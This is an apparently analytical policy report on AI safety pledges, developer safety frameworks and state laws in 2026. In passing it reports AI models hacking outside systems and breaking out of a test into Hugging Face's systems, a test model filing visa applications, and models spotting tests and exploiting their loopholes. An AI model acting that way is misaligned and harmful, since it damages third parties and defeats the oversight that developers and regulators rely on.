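Trump thought outside inspection of AI models would be difficult. "They're very complex," he told reporters. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with misuse of the models, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to treat a company's broken promise as deception. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort, and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement.

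### The cases for and against the accord

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions unanswered. (The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is another name for the accord.)

This view has some merit. The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments in at least one respect, because it describes particular bodies that a company must set up. Whether a company has an external auditor is less open to dispute than whether it has "empowered" its safety staff. The companies also acted when new federal law looked unlikely. Congress was at an impasse, Trump opposed legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that an earlier House report on AI policy had become obsolete. For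 the autumn of 2026, the realistic alternative to a voluntary accord may have been nothing. The signatories also accepted in writing that it might later make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations".

The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need "binding enforcement or federal oversight". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, goes further and says that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. He thinks the race leads companies to make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the American public. This resembles Dougherty's account of the requisitions, because a developer that rushes a model out keeps the extra sales but shares the damage from an accident with everyone else.

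Two of the signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, called the accord "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The White House adviser David Sacks was more satisfied, and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a company will act on bad news that it could keep to itself. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI's leaders had the information and did not act on it, which is evidence against relying on internal checks. The accord addresses part of this problem, because such warnings would bypass the executives and go to an independent committee of directors. But directors might not delay a valuable product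 on an auditor's advice, since the board answers to shareholders, who gain from early release, and the accord does not penalise it for ignoring the auditor.

### What has happened since September

The administration set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and similar problems.

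That system could supply some of what the accord lacks, since it would give the government certain information. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to Stan, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid responsibility. But they discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, and it is unclear what they would do to a company that ignored the warning.

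On 3 December the task force met all six companies and agreed the dates in the table above. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) describes the deadlines as binding, citing Semafor, but adds that nobody knows what the penalty is for missing one. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary, which fits better with the lack of any announced penalty.

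Under the new dates a company can be late, which was impossible under the September text, but the dates are easy to meet. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December and keep its promise even if the audit took years, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. It can write its own "minimum internal standards" and set them as low as it likes. The board committee need only "aim" to meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

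Only one of the five things the companies promised in December, the plan for internal controls, must be made public. Outsiders can check in January whether each company has published its plan, but they may need help from the company or the administration to find out whether an auditor is at work. The companies could easily fix this by naming their auditors and publishing at least a summary of the auditors' findings.

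### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two other pledges date from the last weeks of 2026. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), issued on 9 November, affirms a common responsibility to build AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the Dumfries House Principles in early December, after a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland about two months earlier led to their creation. The Ditchley Foundation drafted the principles, so they are not strictly a promise to a government.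 The ten principles commit developers to models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that stay under human control, but LaCasse finds it unclear whether they bind anyone. Both pledges are too new for a record of compliance, and the wording of the principles would make it hard to compile one.

### Did companies keep the promises that benefited them?

The states were more likely to fill their quotas when paying brought them a private benefit, such as protection by a nearby army. A rough version of the same test is possible for AI companies because Wang and colleagues scored each part of the 2023 commitments separately. The counts below come from their study. The last column is mostly inference, though Wang and colleagues also think market forces encourage companies to report what their models can do.

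| Promise | Signatories with public evidence | What a company gains by keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 of 16 | Advertising |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 of 16 | Contacts and influence, at little cost |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 of 16 | Some protection from blame for misuse |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 8 of 16, at least in part | Early warning of faults |
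| Protect model weights | 5 of 16, at least in part | Protection for its most valuable property |
| Share non-public safety information with government | 2 of 16 | Perhaps official goodwill |
| Test for every kind of danger named in the pledge | 2 of 16 | Fewer accidents, but more expense and delay |
| Help citizens understand AI | None | Little that its rivals would not share |

The top and bottom of the table fit the private benefit explanation well. A company that sells a model benefits from describing what it can do, and would probably have done so without any pledge. Teaching the public about AI helps every developer about equally, and none of the sixteen could show that it had met this part of the promise. But this indicator was among the vaguest, so the researchers may have failed to find evidence because it was unclear what would count.

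The low score for protecting model weights may still fit the explanation, because it probably reflects secrecy more than neglect. The White House asked companies to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", and a company that loses them hands years of expensive work to a rival, so this should have been one of the easiest promises to keep. But companies don't benefit from telling people how they protect their weights, and the study used only what they disclosed. Neglect at some companies remains possible.

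The lack of evidence that companies reward people for reporting flaws is harder to explain this way. A reward scheme works only if people know about it, so a company with a good one has a strong reason to advertise it. Yet half of the signatories showed no evidence of a scheme that covered their AI systems. Some may have had few AI systems of their own to test, and others may not have wanted outsiders to look for faults that the company would then have to fix. Wang and colleagues cite research that found company policies can discourage outside investigators, who fear legal action if they test a model without permission.

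Government testing may offer developers another kind of private benefit. Two companies had testing agreements at the end of 2024, and five had them by May 2026, although testing takes a developer's time and exposes its faults to officials. The day before the government announced the new agreements, reports appeared that the Trump administration was considering closer oversight and might require its approval before a model's release. The companies must have started negotiating well before then, so those reports cannot have caused the agreements. But a developer that expected stricter rules had a reason to submit its models for testing voluntarily, because cooperation might persuade the government that it did not need to require testing.

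## What happens to a developer's own safety policy when rivals do not match it?

Anthropic and OpenAI both state in their safety frameworks that their own actions may depend on what their rivals do. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a general promise to stop training any model it could not make safe. The commitments that replaced it apply mainly when Anthropic is well ahead of its competitors, or when all of them have strong safeguards too. But nine months later, Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

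### How a safety framework works

A safety framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes something a model could do that would make it dangerous. The company tests whether any of its models have reached the threshold. If one has, the framework sets out the safeguards it needs, such as tighter security or filters that block dangerous requests. Executives then decide whether the safeguards are good enough to continue training or release the model, or whether to delay or stop.

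On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported early evidence that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive this rating, which required the company to strengthen its safeguards.

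*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticized OpenAI for not yet having worked out how to respond to a Critical rating. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was revising the framework again, and Astra was already close to the Critical threshold.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that a company's tests could also miss a dangerous ability before release, because models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

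### Who can change the rules

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's own structure. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and keep a log of the changes.

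Anthropic needs only its own board's approval to change its safety policy, whereas amending the Articles of Confederation took the consent of thirteen legislatures. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It can therefore fix a bad rule quickly, but rivals deciding how careful to be cannot rely on a promise that the board could change next month.

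Anthropic has set up some checks on itself. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer examines whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

A framework also depends on the people who apply it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

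### OpenAI's and Google's positions on rivals

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added a clause that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the rival's.

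The public acknowledgement is valuable because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI was using the clause. But OpenAI alone judges whether it has met the conditions, and a rival's carelessness makes the condition about overall risk easier to meet. Once one company has released a dangerous model, a similar model from OpenAI adds less to the total danger than it would alone. A third developer with the same clause could then cite both models as grounds for using it. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it.

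In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing certain training runs, though it was still writing the framework that would put this into practice. OpenAI also thinks slowing down will take more than individual restraint, and in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* it calls for collective action among developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives.

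Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended its safeguards to the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. Its parent company, Google, had just dropped a 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, which it had made after staff protests over a military project. Google cited competition and a complex geopolitical situation, as Wildeford recounts.

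### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the company rewrote the policy, describes itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that under the original policy Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

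The old promise was a general rule with an exception. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

The rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026 as version 3.0. Anthropic has amended it four times since, and version 3.4 was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The company now separates its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

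The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is clearest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model be able to argue strongly that even hackers backed by a leading state could not steal it and cause a catastrophe. It also recommends controls that would stop the developer's own chief executive from getting around the rules on the model's use. Anthropic itself promises projects such as ambitious security research and close monitoring of its internal AI development, but does not guarantee how safe such a model would be.

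An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. The table summarises these commitments, and its last row adds a situation the appendix does not cover.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
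| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

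In the situation its commitments do not cover, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". But if it found that AI was creating a high level of risk across the industry, and went ahead partly because its models added little to that risk, it would have to publish an analysis of its competitors and of its efforts to get governments to act. If that argument played a major part in the decision, the board and the trust would have to approve the risk report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

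Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. Pennsylvania and Delaware attached much the same condition to the impost of 1783. A state that held out kept its own import duties, but a developer that holds out may also increase the danger to everyone.

The commitments for the first two situations also start late, only once a model is "highly capable". Anthropic defines this as a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times their cost, or one that helps to at least double the pace of AI progress. For example, if developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81 times.

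In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. But a company could rely heavily on AI for its research and still not meet this test. Neither commitment to delay would then apply unless the model could also replace the research staff.

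### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" and said it wanted to prepare for it.

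This argument goes further than any a delinquent state could have made. In Dougherty's example, a state that paid alone lost money, but the union still gained. Anthropic claims that pausing alone could make the world less safe, in which case keeping the promise would defeat its purpose. That claim depends mainly on whether Anthropic's presence among the leading developers reduces the danger more than its own models and the competition it creates increase it.

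In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that responsible practices spread through a "Race to the Top", in which they attract talented staff and rivals copy them to compete for the same people. But he concedes that a company in the lead "also accelerates the field".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. Some of them argue that it has brought the industry closer to recursive self-improvement,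 in which AI builds better AI without human guidance.

Neither side can easily prove its case, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. The policy gives a good deal of weight to Anthropic's own judgement of this question, and the company has an obvious interest in concluding that its work makes the world safer.

### How much do the frameworks commit companies to?

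In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria. They did the work for SaferAI, an organisation that studies how developers manage risk, and drew the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

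The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. These scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored only what companies had written down, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests.

A company that matched the highest scorer on each criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where such a company would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent.

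At least one competitor had already adopted each of these practices, so a company would find it hard to argue that competition made any of them impossible. It could still argue that adopting all of them together would be too great a burden. But many governance measures are a small burden compared with delaying a model. Even so, most of the companies scored nothing for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored nothing for involving internal auditors.

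Stelling and colleagues also found that vague wording made it hard to predict what companies would do or to tell whether they had kept a commitment. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept.

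In their assessment, Stelling and colleagues also note that several companies measured the risk from their models relative to their competitors' models, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. If five developers each reason that their own release would add little danger because the other four will release anyway, all five will release their models, even though this reasoning could not justify any of them going first.

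### Delays at a company's own expense

Developers have also accepted burdens that no competitor had to match. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is how a framework should work, although the companies still released the models.

The clearest case came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, for its next model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which carries a TechCrunch report, gives the new start as January instead of November. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and make its behaviour more reliable. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls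 for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. It had recently held back new models from general release until it could improve its filters against misuse, and had restricted its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei's account of both delays.

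OpenAI also took on a burden after its models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent. This is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, because OpenAI was responding to a public failure and had its reputation to repair.

The six-week delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than its length suggests. The company continued smaller-scale research in the meantime, which Amodei expected to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Protecting the weights is also in the company's own interest, and a reputation for caution helps it recruit. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, but it gives no sign that they punished the company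 for it.

Outsiders cannot easily verify a delay either, because they do not know when training would otherwise have begun. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the testing group METR, access similar to an employee's. These evaluators may be able to confirm the original schedule if the company lets them publish it.

Anthropic's plans for recursive self-improvement suggest how much restraint it is willing to show alone. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long, which Amodei calls an experiment and the company may extend. For now, it will do only part of what it thinks every developer should have to do, much as most states met only part of their requisitions.

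### Conditional compliance or a badly designed first draft?

Anthropic may have changed its policy because it was unwilling to keep burdensome promises that its rivals had not made, or because it found that its early rules did not work. Its change log helps to distinguish between these explanations.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Allowed up to six months between full rounds of tests, instead of three | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
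| March 2025 | Stopped promising to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels |
| May 2025 | No longer required its current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model did not greatly affect the risks in question |
| February 2026 | Replaced the general promise to pause with commitments that depend on competitors | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
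| July 2026 | Clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count as a dramatic acceleration | The threshold had proved hard to define |

Only the February 2026 change was based on what rivals might do. The others look more like fixes, although some also made the policy easier to satisfy. Anthropic had trouble following the first version. In 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and that the policy needed more flexibility.

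However, bad design does not explain why Anthropic gave up the general promise to pause. In October 2024 it made the policy more flexible and kept the promise, and it could have done the same in 2026. That year it replaced its rigid lists of safeguards with a duty to argue that a model was safe, but it left itself free to go ahead without meeting that duty if a close competitor was careless.

The written policy now makes compliance conditional. But the states Ellsworth described stopped paying after others had defaulted, whereas Anthropic changed its promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. Anthropic's change is closer to Madison's worry about states doubting one another.

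The rewrite also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic now sets public safety goals as well, which it describes as less than "hard commitments". According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of these goals nearly three months early, in October 2026, when it finished a system for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards against biological weapons. This suggests that Anthropic was not only looking for a way out of its promises, although the goal required no delay to any model and Anthropic judged its own success.

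If Anthropic was using its rivals only as a "pretext", as Randolph thought states had used each other's defaults, it would probably avoid delays that put it at a disadvantage once its policy no longer required them. The delay in November is only moderate evidence against this, because Anthropic was among the leaders and the delay brought it some benefits. A harder test may come in January, when a competitor may have moved ahead. Amodei has said that Anthropic could postpone training again if its security is not ready.

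## Who can compel an AI developer today?

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires an AI developer to keep its safety promises. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission can impose much larger fines on developers that offer their models in Europe. Private parties can also sue, though usually over harm or deception rather than the broken promise.

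### Why there is no federal law

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a national framework for AI legislation. A week later, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that there was new momentum for a law but no plan to pass one, and that Republicans disagreed about AI's effects on voters and children. Democrats also opposed the framework. According to Mueller's *White House doubles down on AI bill* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, still hoped for a bipartisan bill but called it a "big challenge".

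By September some developers were themselves asking for regulation. Their warnings met "political intransigence", according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Trump opposed new rules. When a reporter at the White House asked him on 29 September why the country should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described agreement in Congress as elusive.

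The administration had asked for a federal law six months earlier, which could be consistent with its opposition to regulation. It has also wanted to override state AI laws, and a federal statute could do that without giving any federal body the power to enforce safety promises.

The developers' requests also deserve some suspicion. According to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (April 2026), companies can propose sweeping policies knowing they probably won't be adopted, and still claim to have warned Washington. A company's support for regulation means more when a specific bill has a real chance of passing.

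### Senator Cruz's objection

On the day six companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that could have led to penalties. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release and put a safety plan in place. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner called the request "as pared down as possible" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

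Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

Unanimous consent lets the Senate skip committee work, debate and a recorded vote. It suits uncontroversial bills. If each of the 100 senators independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting, the request would still fail about 63 percent of the time. Warner's bill was so new that it did not yet have a number, and senators often make such requests expecting an objection, because objecting puts their opponents on record.

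Cruz therefore blocked only the shortcut, and the Senate could still pass the bill by majority vote, although it usually takes 60 senators to end debate first. The House would also have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber overrode a veto. Two other senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were already trying the ordinary route by pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). New York's refusal of the impost in 1786 was a much stronger veto, because the Articles gave Congress no other way to get the tax.

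Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner", and presented AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

The complaint about haste had some force because the bill did not have a number. Cruz said he was working on an alternative, a bill about catastrophic risk, with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But that was not moving quickly either. Everett and Gold (2026) had reported that morning, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

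Republicans also disagreed among themselves. The next day Cruz blocked Marsha Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes a long-running quarrel between the two over how to regulate AI. Hawley wanted mandatory testing before release, while Thom Tillis, another Republican, preferred that the industry set its own rules, perhaps with a certificate like those for quality management.

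Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that self-imposed rules could work. He asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves instead of maximising the value of their shares. His point about incentives holds even if Trump is right about the executives' characters.

Warner promised to keep pushing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), but he expected Congress to stay away until after the 3 November elections. Several AI bills were pending in December, and none had become law.

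### California's law

California has gone further than any other state in holding AI developers to their promises. The main duties in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

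Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the dangers of using a model inside the company. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

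Under the penalty section in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

A developer's framework might promise outside testing before the release of any model above a certain threshold. If the policy were purely voluntary, a developer that released such a model without that testing would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit for deception. Under SB 53, the attorney general could sue it for breaking the framework, without having to prove that anyone was harmed or relied on the promise. Falsely claiming that the testing took place would probably be a separate violation, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. A company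 can defend a statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time.

California also avoids the choice Hamilton described between a mere recommendation and an army, because the attorney general brings a case against a company and a judge decides it. Cruz said he wanted judges to have this role, although he was talking about a federal system.

### What a company can still do under SB 53

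California's law lets each developer decide what its own framework requires, then makes the developer liable if it fails to meet those requirements.

A company can also change its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval. These provisions would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its general promise to pause, as it did in February 2026. The text also does not require a company to put every safety promise into the framework, so a company could keep its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document. A court might have to decide which document counted.

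The penalty may even discourage precise promises, because the state can hardly fine a company for breaking vague ones like those Stelling and colleagues found before SB 53 took effect. The law sets a minimum by requiring a framework to describe the company's approach to each subject, but a lawyer protecting the company would still remove firm commitments where possible. This is an inference from how the penalty works, and comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026 would help test it.

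The fines are small for these companies. A million dollars is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, and 0.002 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Fines for several violations could add up, and a company would want to avoid a public trial, but the fine alone would rarely justify delaying a valuable model.

### How would California find out?

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would have to depend on news reports, employee tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, admitted that it "does a little, not enough".

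Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how they assess the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. This gives officials information about models that the public may not know exist. But the company writes the summary, and the public cannot obtain it through the state's open-records law. Starting in 2027, the public will instead get a yearly report that combines and anonymises information about safety incidents.

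Employees could fill some of the gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law forbids companies from retaliating against workers who report catastrophic risks and requires an anonymous reporting channel. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. These limits matter more here than in many industries because a breach of a safety framework may leave no trace outside the company.

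Supporters of the law see it as a way to collect evidence for better laws later. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that regulators who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. California therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions while public bodies check their claims. The report still argues that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the companies' reports.

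### The incident that California's law missed

California said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The break-in looked like the sort of event that an AI safety law should bring to the state's attention.

The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" shows how this could happen. It covers these events:

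- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

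A model can break into another company's computers without doing anything on this list. Most of the listed events are disasters that have already happened, but a break-in that injures nobody is more useful as a warning. The company must report a qualifying event within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have enacted his earlier bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after eight California members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening, and he later signed the narrower SB 53. California may be a cautious enforcer because it is home to many of the leading developers and would lose more than other states by driving them away. Newsom could have had other reasons for the veto, though.

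The reporting threshold did not stop the state from investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an inquiry into the incident, and at the end of September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that the state is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. An investigation is still far from a penalty, but OpenAI cannot simply decline to answer a subpoena as it could a journalist's question.

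Bonta evidently wants more power than he has. On 1 December, CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* covered a proposal by Bonta and a state senator to slow AI development with "speed limits". SB 53 does not limit how fast a company may develop AI.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

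Unlike California, New York requires developers to register with the state. Its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, opened the registration system in November, and a new office in the department will oversee incident reports. On 17 November the state attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* gives 1 January 2027 as both the registration deadline and the date the law takes effect, so New York has not yet been able to penalize anyone under it.

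A permanent unit could matter more than the larger fines. A $3 million penalty is still small for a leading developer, but staff who read these frameworks every day are more likely to notice when a company departs from one. Illinois has its own law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

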